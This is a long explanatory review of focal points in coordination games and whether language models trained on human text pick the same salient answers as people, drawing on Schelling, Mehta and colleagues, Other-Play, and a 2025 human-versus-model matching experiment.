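# Does training on human text give language models human-like focal points?

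## What is a focal point, and why would an AI partner need human ones?

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that players expect one another to choose because it stands out, even though the payoffs do not favour it. The idea comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain how people can coordinate without communicating. For instance, two friends who lose each other in a crowd may both walk back to the entrance.

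AI systems now face the same problem. Large language models, programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, increasingly work alongside people and other programs, sometimes with no chance to agree on a plan beforehand. Their training may have given them some sense of what people find obvious. Testing this requires knowing how focal points work among people and how researchers measure them.

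### Schelling's problems

In one of his informal experiments, Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails. They would win if they gave the same answer as a partner given the same instruction. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails. Someone who says heads when randomly paired with a member of that group would win 86% of the time, compared with half the time for someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

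Schelling's better-known problem concerns two strangers who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Many of the people he first asked were Yale students, and a large share of them chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. In Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he explained that most New England students in the 1950s attended single-sex colleges, couples met in New York, and all their trains ran to Grand Central. Later students he asked almost never gave that answer. He expected Paris to be easier because most people would go to the Eiffel Tower.

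Schelling traced the question to a road trip with two college friends. They lost one another in San Antonio and realised that it could happen again anywhere. Each spent an afternoon working out privately where to go next time, and that evening they found that all three had chosen the main post office. They had looked for a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could point out, and that public transport reaches. They also had a reason of their own, as their mothers were writing to them care of general delivery and they already collected mail at main post offices.

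### Why the payoffs do not settle the matter

Heads-or-tails is a pure coordination game, in which the players earn a reward only for making the same choice and do not care which one. Each cell in the table below gives Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone. Heads–heads is one, because a player who switches to tails alone drops from 1 to 0, and tails–tails is another for the same reason. The payoffs don't distinguish the two, since swapping the words "heads" and "tails" leaves the table unchanged. The difficulty grows with the number of options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) considers two players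 who must name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers win, and equilibrium theory gives no reason to prefer any of them over the others. People nonetheless often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy as neutral if renaming the options would leave it unchanged. In a game with *n* options, if both players are neutral and the theory treats them alike, each must choose every option with probability 1/*n*, so they match with probability 1/*n*. A player who ignores labels cannot distinguish heads-or-tails from a game that rewards the players for naming *different* sides, because the two games' payoff tables differ only in how one player's options are named. People do well at matching, since both can say heads, but when they have to differ, they have no way to coordinate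 unless something, such as their names, marks out which of them should say tails.

So people beat chance by using labels. A label may be a word, a colour or a position on the page. *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points* (Sitzia and Zheng, 2019) describes labels more generally as any cues that have no bearing on the payoffs.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of success is the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly drawn players give the same answer. Some papers call it the coordination index. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

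agreement rate = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

The numerator counts the ordered pairs of people who agree, and the denominator counts all ordered pairs. Suppose six of ten people choose option A, three choose B and one chooses C. There are 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36 agreeing pairs out of 10×9 = 90, so the agreement rate is 0.4.

An agreement rate of 0.4 would be very high with a hundred options but poor with two. The normalised coordination index (NCI) corrects for this by multiplying the agreement rate by the number of options, which here gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Random choice scores 1 on average, so these ten people did slightly better than chance. The maximum NCI is the number of options, here 3, so a score of 2 is perfect agreement on a two-option question but far from it on a ten-option one. In Schelling's coin experiment, the agreement rate comes to 0.75 and the NCI to 1.5.

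### What people pick and what they match on

People can match more often than chance without thinking about their partner, for example if most of them simply like saying heads. To distinguish this from strategic matching, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) put the same questions to two groups of students in *The Nature of Salience*. The 88 students in the picking group only had to give an answer, while the 90 in the matching group tried to give the same answer as an unseen partner. The table shows each group's most common answer and the share of the group that gave it.

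| Question | Picking | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| A side of a coin | heads, 76% | heads, 87% |
| A flower | rose, 35% | rose, 67% |
| A boy's name | John, 9% | John, 50% |
| A day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| A colour | blue, 39% | red, 59% |
| A positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |

Agreement changed least for the coin, where most of it was present even when students had no reason to match. For names and dates, the students' answers varied widely when they had no reason to match, but about half chose the same name when they were rewarded for matching.

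Three kinds of salience help to sort these results. An answer has primary salience if it comes to mind first when nothing depends on matching anyone. It has secondary salience if a player expects it to come to mind first for the other player. The rose plausibly has both, because it occurs to many people and people know that it does. Secondary salience would explain the move from blue to red if the students thought red was more likely to occur to somebody else, whatever colour had occurred to them.

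An option has Schelling salience if a rule that singles out one answer, such as "take the first", selects it, whether or not it comes to mind first. The number question is the clearest example. Few pickers can have written 1, since even their favourite, 7, drew only 11%. A student who considered only what other people tend to think of would have had little reason to switch to 1. But 1 is the first positive number, and no comparable rule leads to 7. Ballestero and colleagues note that Schelling salience need not rest on any belief about what others would pick unprompted. The three travellers' choice of the post office also relied partly on Schelling salience, since they required a place that a city has only one of.

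A rule like this works only if the other player is likely to think of it too. Sitzia and Zheng recount an example by the economist Michael Bacharach in which two players each secretly mark one of 20 wooden blocks and win if they mark the same one. Two blocks are red and 18 are yellow. One of the yellow blocks has a wavy grain, and all the others have a straight one. The wavy block is unique, unlike the red ones, but its grain is easy to miss. Suppose the partner has noticed the grain with probability *p*. A partner who has noticed it marks the wavy block, and a partner who hasn't marks one of the red blocks at random. Marking the wavy block then wins with probability *p*, and marking a red one wins with probability (1 − *p*)/2, so the wavy block is the better choice only if *p* exceeds one third.

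Seeing more detail therefore doesn't help on its own, and can hurt. A program that inspects every block at high resolution will find the odd one at once, but will lose by marking it if its partner is a person who only glanced at the colours, so the program also needs information about what people notice.

### Two accounts of how people do it

Economists disagree about the reasoning behind these choices. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people reason in levels. Players at the lowest level pick whatever first appeals to them. Players one level up pick what they expect the lowest-level players to pick, and those at higher levels respond to their beliefs about the levels below. John Maynard Keynes described the same layered reasoning in 1936, using a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. In cognitive hierarchy theory, every focal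 point starts with an unreflective preference that lowest-level players have or are believed to have. Higher-level players anticipate this preference and amplify it by choosing accordingly.

In team reasoning, a player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what will the other player do, and what should I do in reply?" She looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, then does her own part. Neither player needs a prior leaning towards the option that the rule selects.

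The accounts predict different choices when the odd one out is also unattractive. Suppose a list names three famous islands and one dull industrial town. Hardly anyone would pick the town or guess that others had picked it, so reasoning that starts from people's leanings should end at one of the islands. Team reasoners can settle on the town, because the rule "choose the one that is not an island" gives a single answer, while "choose an island" leaves three. A researcher can test this by asking some people to pick, others to guess what somebody else picked, and others to try to match a partner's choice, and then checking whether the matchers' choices follow the guessers' answers.

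Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments of this kind, one with the Amsterdam and one with the Nottingham questions that researchers have since put to language models. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, which makes it harder to explain all focal points with a single mechanism. In *Focal Points Revisited*, a later test of team reasoning against its rivals, Bardsley says there is still no firm consensus on how people coordinate.

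The dispute matters for building a machine partner. If people reason in levels, the machine mainly needs good statistics about what occurs to people. If they reason as a team, it needs to find the rule they would find, which may lead to an option that people seldom mention on their own.

### Partners who have never met

Computer scientists encountered the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The simplest way to train a program for a cooperative game is self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. Self-play rewards any convention that works between the copies. A convention is a shared way of acting that works because everyone follows it, though another would have worked as well. In heads-or-tails, one training run may settle on heads and another on tails, depending on chance events early in training. Each resulting agent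 scores perfectly with its own copies, but the two agents never match when they are paired with each other, which researchers call cross-play.

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well, from the first encounter, with a partner never met in training. Hu and colleagues introduced it as a formal problem in 2020, and they defined the partner more narrowly as an agent that someone else has trained independently by the same method. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the central idea as changing the training process so that any two such agents end up with compatible conventions.

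Hu and colleagues' own method, Other-Play, does this by removing the choices that depend on arbitrary labels. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of renaming its parts that leave the game unchanged. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself for which the parts have been renamed by a randomly drawn symmetry. If π is the agent's strategy, φ the renaming and *J* the score that a pair of strategies earns, self-play maximises *J*(π, π), whereas Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π, φ(π)). A habit such as "pull the third lever" no longer helps the pair coordinate, because the partner's third lever may be any of the levers.

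Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn its payoff if they choose the same one. Nine levers have a payoff of 1, and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine because the payoff is higher. When paired with a stranger trained the same way, they match about one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they could still identify if the levers were renamed. Every agent trained this way makes the same choice, so they earn 0.9 even with a stranger.

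Other-Play is an excellent solution when the payoffs distinguish one option from the others. But in a pure coordination game, all the options are symmetric, so an agent that ignores their labels can do no better than choose at random, as Ballestero and colleagues' argument about neutral strategies implies. In Schelling's coin game, an Other-Play agent would match its human partners half the time. The people in that game matched one another three times in four by using the labels, which Other-Play ignores.

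Hu and colleagues had good reason to discard the information in labels, because their agents share only a method and an exact description of the game. Anwar and colleagues object that even the shared description is unrealistic. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the game is common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. But rescue robots from different manufacturers in an earthquake zone would each have a slightly different model of their task. Human partners also don't fit the assumptions, because they have not trained by Other-Play and already share labels learned over a lifetime.

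### Why people are the better target

No agent can coordinate reliably with every possible partner in a pure coordination game, so its designer can't avoid the question of whose labels it should learn. Suppose one partner always says heads and another always says tails. An agent that says heads with probability *p* matches the first with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, and at least one of these is no greater than a half. With *n* options and *n* partners who each always choose a different one, the agent's chances of matching them add up to 1, so it matches at least one of them no more than 1/*n* of the time. Ballestero and colleagues prove that, in general, 1/*n* is the highest success rate any strategy can guarantee against every possible partner, and that choosing at random achieves it.

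More intelligence would not solve this problem, because the two partners require opposite choices and the agent has to move before it can tell which one it has met. If the game repeats, the agent can watch its partner and adapt, but it still needs a first move, and its early mistakes worsen its results. To do better than chance on the first move, it must expect some partners more than others.

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork, who study agents that join unfamiliar teams, accept this. Anwar and colleagues say the goal amounts to learning the best response to a population of agents, which leaves open which population to use. Designers commonly generate one by training many varied agents, but producing enough variety remains difficult. A synthetic population also may not behave like the partners the agent will eventually have. In the cooking game Overcooked, self-play agents performed worse with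 human partners because of such a mismatch.

Working with people is a better-defined aim because the population of partners already exists and researchers can sample it. If a share *q*ⱼ of people choose option *j*, and the agent chooses it with probability *p*ⱼ, the two match with probability Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ. The agent does best by always choosing the most common human answer. A human prior is the set of expectations the agent has about what people will do before it has seen its partner act.

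Agreement within a group does not show that the group has such a prior. The ten people in the earlier example split 6, 3 and 1 over A, B and C. If ten programs split 1, 3 and 6 over the same options, both groups would have an agreement rate of 0.4. But a person and a program drawn at random would match only 21% of the time, which is worse than the 33% expected by chance. Programs whose answers followed the human split exactly would match people 46% of the time, while a program that always said A would match them 60% of the time, so the most humanlike spread of answers is not the best for coordinating with people.

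People could learn models' focal points instead of the other way around. This is reasonable for a tool that someone uses every day, and users surely do some of it. But it helps little the first time a person works with a model, and a developer can retrain a model far more easily than the public can learn the habits of each new release.

Aiming to match "people" is too vague, because focal points depend on which people are choosing and when. Schelling's Yale students would have found one another under the clock at Grand Central, but his later students would have gone elsewhere. A machine that has learned the focal points of the wrong group or period may coordinate with its partner less often than one that chooses at random.

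## Why might human text supply them, and how could one tell?

A developer could find out what people consider obvious by asking them, but no survey could cover every situation in which an agent might have to guess. Human writing already covers a great many. The argument for expecting human focal points in a language model has three steps:

1. People's writing contains traces of what they mention, what they prefer and what they expect of one another.
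2. A program cannot predict this writing well without learning those regularities.
3. A model that has learned them starts with a human prior, which an agent trained only by self-play has no way to discover.

### What self-play cannot discover

The claim about self-play is the easiest to establish. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), ten agents learned to drive around a grid. In some training runs they kept to one side of the road, and in others to the opposite side, much as self-play agents may settle on either heads or tails. The rewards favour neither side, so an agent could not have learned from further self-play which side a particular society uses.

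A few observations of that society could. Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the training objective to

reward in the game + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the observed moves, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would make move *a* in situation *s*, and λ sets how much the observations count. The agents then learned the right convention from very little data. Imitation alone failed with the same data, because the observations were enough to identify the convention but not to teach an agent to drive.

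Pretraining might supply many such observations. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, tried a version of this in a game where Alice sees which of five balls carry a reward and Bob does not. Alice can only say a number from 1 to 5, and Bob picks up a ball or quits. Many codes would work perfectly, but people would expect Bob to take the ball that Alice names. Hu and Sadigh had a language model judge how well each move fitted a written instruction, then trained an agent to earn rewards without straying far from those judgements. The agent learned the code people would expect. However, a person had to specify in the instruction that Bob should select the same number as Alice, so the experiment does not show that the model would have preferred that code unprompted.

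### From predicting words to modelling people

Predicting text can teach a language model about the people who wrote it, because knowing about the author helps to predict the rest of the text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 articles, none of which identified its author's type. A simple classifier could still identify the type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article.

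Andreas concludes only that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. The network he studied had no settled beliefs of its own and continued text in the manner of whichever author the context suggested. A request to name a colour gives a model very little evidence about whose answer to predict.

Better prediction also does not always make a model more like people. Readers anticipate upcoming words, and these expectations affect how they read. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining reading behaviour. They attribute this to the models' vast training data and superior memory. Reading is a different task from matching, but a model that has read far more than its partner may find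 an answer obvious that the partner would never think of. This risk resembles the one in Bacharach's game with the wooden blocks.

### What people write about and what they choose

How often people write about something can be a poor guide to how often it happens. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that a text is more likely to mention a person dying than breathing, even though people breathe far more often, because breathing is too obvious to report. Researchers call this reporting bias. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), it affects people too, since blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information in what sighted people say.

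Larger models seem to overcome some of this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, and large models followed human judgements more closely than small ones. The bias may sometimes even help with focal points. For a player trying to name the same flower as a partner, the most mentioned flower is probably a better guess than the most abundant one, because it is more likely to come to mind.

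A more serious difficulty is that people usually write without trying to match anybody. A model that had learned only which colour people favour would answer blue. Most students in Mehta and colleagues' matching group said red, so the model would match at most 41% of them. To match more, it would need to learn what people expect of each other, which is less directly evident in their writing, or work it out by reasoning.

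Reasoning can lead to a different rule from the one people use. When Ballestero and colleagues asked for a letter of the alphabet, 73% of the people trying to match said "a". Half of the models' answers were "e", the most common letter in English text, and nearly all the rest were "a". When the models had no reason to match, only 8% of their answers were "e", so they were not simply repeating the letter they had seen most. They seem to have used the rule "take the most common letter", whereas people used "take the first". Answering "e" was reasonable because each model was trying to match another model, but it would work badly with a person.

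Some focal points depend on the players' immediate situation, which earlier text can't reveal. When Ballestero and colleagues asked people to match on a month, 36% chose November, compared with 11% of those asked only to pick a month. The participants took the survey on 24 November 2025, which probably explains the answer. The models' most common choice was January. Telling a model the date would partly help, but the model would also have to predict that people would use the date to coordinate.

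Partners may use different labels for the same options. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, observe that focal points typically rely on labels that get their meaning from a prior shared context. For example, the rule "take the first alphabetically" selects the cat in English but the dog in German, because "cat" comes before "dog" but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

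*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether models recognise when no shared convention exists. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light to tell Bob which it is. Bob then guesses, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5. Strangers should remove the wall, because they have no reason to expect that they share a code. But Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog and described this as the natural convention.

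Even a single model may have no stable idea of what is natural. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time at first, but only about 5% of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. Otherwise, it then turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Later models are not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

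Training on text helps considerably when the meanings of words do point to one answer. Hayler and colleagues found that language models matched human scores and used the same strategies as people in Hint–Guess, a game in which one player's hint must lead the other to the right choice. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning have struggled to use these meanings.

### Knowing and acting

A model may predict what people would choose without using that prediction in its own choice. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had several open models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B correctly predicted 97% of the partner's moves. Acting on those predictions would have left it 0.05 points per round short of perfect play, but it fell 0.97 points short, about as far as a player choosing at random.

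These are old models, but the distinction still matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers three possible explanations for such gaps: a model may lack the ability to reason about its partner, may have it but fail to use it unprompted, or may represent the partner's beliefs without connecting them to its own actions. Prompts that make a model think about its partner before it acts have succeeded, which supports the second explanation for some models. A disconnect between belief and action also appeared in a treasure hunt described in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), where a small vision-language model's movements did not follow from the belief it had stated.

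Researchers can look for this gap by measuring knowledge and action separately. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) asks a model to calculate a score for each action, then checks whether the calculation is correct and whether the model takes the action with the highest score. For focal points, researchers could ask a model what most people would choose, then have it try to match a person's choice. If it answers the question correctly but chooses something else, it has the knowledge but fails to use it.

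### Three measurements

Studies of models' focal points measure three different things, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

**Agreement among models** is the agreement rate for two models, or for two copies of one model. It requires no data about people.

Researchers measure **similarity to human answers** by comparing how often models and people choose each option. A common measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σⱼ |*p*(human)ⱼ − *p*(model)ⱼ|, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

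**The match rate** is the probability that a model and a person choose the same option, which, as before, is Σⱼ *p*(human)ⱼ × *p*(model)ⱼ.

Suppose that 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. The table compares four possible partners for them.

| Partner | Agreement with its copies | Distance from human answers | Match rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator (A 60%, B 40%) | 52% | 0 | 52% |
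| Coin toss (A 50%, B 50%) | 50% | 0.1 | 50% |
| Always A | 100% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Always B | 100% | 0.6 | 40% |

Here too, always saying A works better than perfect imitation, so good coordination doesn't require a humanlike distribution. A humanlike distribution doesn't guarantee good coordination either, because the imitator matches people no more often than a partner that copies one randomly chosen person. The partner that always says B always agrees with its copies but matches people less often than a coin toss would.

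A partner that imitates people's mix of answers can match them less often than one that always gives their most common answer. The difference depends on how divided people are. In Mehta and colleagues' coin question, 87% of those trying to match said heads, so a partner that also said heads 87% of the time would match them about 77% of the time, while one that always said heads would match them 87% of the time. If people spread their answers evenly over ten options, every partner matches them 10% of the time, however humanlike it is.

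Aharon and colleagues found that asking models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their NCI to the human level or above, while asking for the most salient option barely raised it. But the NCI measures only how much the models agree with one another. *SimBench* (2025) does compare models with people, using a score based on total variation distance. However, models trained to follow instructions are prompted to estimate the percentage of people who would give each answer, which tests how well they predict people's answers rather than which answer they would give.

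Low similarity is also easy to misread. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models simulating people in operations management experiments often gave answers that were too concentrated, even where the average was about right. This is a flaw when simulating a population, but it could help a model coordinate with people if its answers are concentrated on their most common choice. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) report that nearly all the approaches they tried failed to reproduce human choices in the 11–20 money request game. A player in that game earns a bonus by asking for exactly one unit less than the opponent, so the failure is weak evidence of how well models would match people's choices when both sides are trying to coordinate.

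### Imitating people and replying to them

In longer tasks, the equivalent of always saying A is a best reply, the course of action that earns the most given what people are likely to do. Hu and colleagues note that if designers could predict people accurately, coordinating with them would only require learning a best reply.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared the two approaches in a simplified version of Overcooked, where two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, then trained one imitator on half of the recordings and a second on the other half. The second imitator stood in for a human partner in tests. Paired with it, the first imitator generally scored higher than agents trained in self-play, but lower than an agent trained to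 play with the first imitator. With real people, the agent trained with an imitator still outperformed the self-play agents in most kitchens, though less clearly.

A best reply can fail if the agent mispredicts what people will do. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) warns that an agent can overfit to a simulated partner by finding unusual moves that work with the simulation but not with people, and proposes keeping the agent's play close to human play. In the toy case, suppose the agent believes 60% of people choose B, but only 40% do. It will match 40% of people if it always says B, and 48% if it says B 60% of the time. Always giving one answer matches fewer people when the agent is wrong about the majority, but matches more on average if the agent identifies the majority correctly more than half the time.

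### What would count as evidence

If human text supplies focal points, a model's most common answer should usually be the same as people's, even before the model has seen its partner act. Its match rate with people should then exceed both chance (50% in the toy case) and the rate at which people match one another (52%), and approach the maximum possible, which is the share of people who give the most common answer (60%).

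High match rates would be weaker evidence if the model could have found the answers without learning about people. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever from the payoffs alone, so the same choice by a language model would not show that it learned from human text. A model that always picks the first option may match people who do the same. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the options. Schelling's own problems are also poor tests, because a model may recall from its training data that people said Grand Central. Researchers can avoid this by putting new questions to a new sample of people.

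Even a high match rate on new questions would not show which stage of training produced it. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can help, because post-training can move a model's answers away from human ones, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes.

Researchers could also measure how much data the human prior can replace. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) defines a model's equivalent sample size as the amount of task-specific data that a conventional machine-learning program would need to predict people equally well. In a long-running survey of American households, the equivalent sample size was large for some economic variables and much smaller for others. For focal points, this measure would show how many people a designer would have to survey to predict choices as well without the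 language model.

Match rates near chance on questions where people agree strongly would count against the hypothesis. It would also count against the hypothesis if models, like the partner that always says B, consistently agreed with one another on answers few people give. A model that correctly states what most people would choose but doesn't choose it is more ambiguous evidence. It is a poor partner, but its training may still have taught it the focal point.

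## Do models name the same things as people when any answer is allowed?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Ballestero and colleagues ran with people and language models in November 2025, based on Mehta and colleagues' study. When trying to match a partner on open questions such as "name a city", people and models had the same most common answer on only four of twelve topics. Even so, a person and a model drawn at random would have matched about 30% of the time, nearly as often as two people did. A partner that always gave people's most common answer would have matched them 49% of the time.

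### The experiment

Ballestero and colleagues recruited 301 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant answered 12 questions, naming a professional athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. Participants typed their own answers, so no option could stand out because of its place in a list.

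The researchers assigned participants to three groups at random. The 105 people in the picking group only had to give valid answers. The 99 in the coordination group had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and the 97 in the divergence group had to give a different one. Everyone received a dollar, and anyone with a partner could earn another by succeeding on one randomly chosen question. To discourage people from asking a chatbot, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and hid instructions in the survey page.

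Sixteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, answered the same questions under the same three conditions. Each model answered every question 50 times per condition, with no memory of its earlier answers, for a total of 28,800 answers. In the coordination condition, each model was told that another language model was also choosing and that it would receive a reward only if both gave the same answer.

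The table gives the average agreement rate over the 12 topics.

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| A model and its copy | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Ballestero and colleagues preregistered the predictions that models would be better than people at matching and worse at differing, and both predictions held. Two different models with no reason to match agreed 37% of the time, compared with 31% for two people with money at stake.

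Agreement varied widely between models. DeepSeek-8B, a small model, agreed with its copies only 39% of the time when asked to match, which is not reliably better than people. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 92% of the time when asked to pick, 92% when asked to match and 93% when asked to differ, so the instructions made almost no difference. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement fell from 89% when asked to pick to 79% when asked to match, so it would have matched its copies more often by answering as it did when picking.

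*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, also found substantial agreement between different models in a smaller test. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 tried to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts, and pairs of them agreed about 43% of the time. All five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether models give the same answers as people.

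### When the same habits get in the way

The divergence condition gives some idea of how much of this agreement comes from the models being alike. When the models tried to avoid naming the same letter as their partner, a third of their answers were "q". Over a quarter of their colours were teal, and 30% of their months were September. The models sensibly looked for an unusual answer, but many found the same one. Among people trying to differ, the most common letter was "a", with only 7% of answers.

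Ballestero and colleagues explain this with a simple result. A player who chooses at random among *n* options will differ from any partner with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, and no strategy can guarantee a higher probability. Two copies of a deterministic program given the same prompt will always give the same answer, so they will succeed at matching and fail at differing however well they understand the game.

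If that is right, adding randomness should help models differ and stop them from matching. Ballestero and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Ten of the models could run at both extremes. Their agreement rose in all three conditions at the lowest temperature and fell at the highest, but the fall was not large enough to rule out chance. At both extremes, the models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

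The models could diverge more with a different procedure. When Ballestero and colleagues had them write out up to 100 valid answers and then draw one at random, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, compared with 27% in the divergence condition. So the models could produce many other answers, but didn't use them when left to choose their own method.

Other researchers have found the same imbalance in more abstract games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of one model usually beat the score that equilibrium theory predicts, especially when they needed to choose the same action. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell below that score when they needed to choose different actions.

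### What the models wrote before answering

Many of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort these texts by the main strategy they described, without telling it which condition each text came from.

In the picking condition, most texts either mentioned no strategy or described naming the obvious answer. In the coordination condition, the most common strategies were secondary salience (guessing what the partner would think of) and Schelling salience (looking for an answer that is special in some way). Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy shifted its reasoning from secondary to Schelling salience. In the divergence condition, models mostly wrote about choosing something obscure, and some tried to avoid obscure answers that a partner would also think of.

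Moving from the picking task to the coordination task changed the models' reasoning much more than it changed how often they agreed. The share of texts that described anticipating or coordinating with a partner rose by 68 percentage points, while agreement between copies rose by 14. Some models presumably agreed so often when picking that they had little room to improve, but others described the need to coordinate and still failed to match their partner's answer.

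The coordination and divergence prompts told the models to think thoroughly before answering, but the picking prompt did not, so some of the rise from 58% to 72% could be due to the extra instruction. More thinking can by itself make answers more alike. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models to name things with no partner to match, and 22 of the 25 models whose reasoning could be turned off gave more conventional answers with it on.

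It can't account for everything, because the same instruction went with higher agreement in one condition and lower in the other. The models' answers also changed in ways that suited the goal. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers when they were picking and 79% when they were trying to match, as expected of a player looking for a number that is unique in some way.

### Which answers people and models gave

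Ballestero and colleagues list the five most common answers for people and for the 16 models together. They do not report how often a person and a model would match, but one can estimate this from the lists by multiplying the share of people who gave each answer by its share of the models' answers, then adding the products.

For letters, "a" made up 73% of people's answers and 46% of model answers, while "e" made up 6% of people's answers and 50% of model answers. The chance that a person and a model match is 0.73 × 0.46 + 0.06 × 0.50, or about 37%, since the other letters add almost nothing. Two people would have a 54% chance of matching, based on the same lists.

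The table gives these estimates for all 12 topics in the coordination condition. The percentages after the answers are the shares of people and of model answers.

| Topic | People's favourite | Models' favourite | Two people match | A person and a model match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | rose, 84% | rose, 94% | 71% | 79% |
| Colour | blue, 60% | blue, 82% | 44% | 54% |
| Food | pizza, 43% | pizza, 75% | 20% | 34% |
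| Character trait | honesty, 32% | honesty, 57% | 12% | 20% |
| Letter | a, 73% | e, 50% | 54% | 37% |
| Shape | square, 49% | circle, 63% | 34% | 27% |
| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% | 30% | 26% |
| Car manufacturer | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% | 29% | 23% |
| Positive number | 2, 33% | 1, 79% | 17% | 18% |
| Month | November, 36% | January, 51% | 22% | 16% |
| Disease | cancer, 51% | influenza, 33% | 28% | 12% |
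| Athlete | Michael Jordan, 28% | LeBron James, 37% | 13% | 12% |
| **Average** | | | **31%** | **30%** |

The 31% average for two people agrees with the figure Ballestero and colleagues calculated from the complete answers, so leaving out the rarer answers has little effect. Including them could raise the average for a person and a model by about one percentage point.

These match rates are well above chance. The models would match people 37% of the time on letters and 16% on months, compared with 4% and 8% for random choice. Random choice would hardly ever succeed for flowers or cities, which have hundreds of possible answers. The models must have some information about what people say, and it must have come from their training, since they were not shown their partners' choices.

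The nearly equal rates of 30% and 31% combine two different results. On the four topics where people and models had the same favourite, a model would have matched a person 47% of the time, compared with 37% for two people. Models did better here because they gave the favourite more consistently, which is the advantage of always saying A in the earlier toy case. If the favourite flower is the rose, for example, a model nearly always says "rose", while people sometimes say "daisy". On the other eight topics, a model would have matched a person 21% of the time, compared with 28% for two people.

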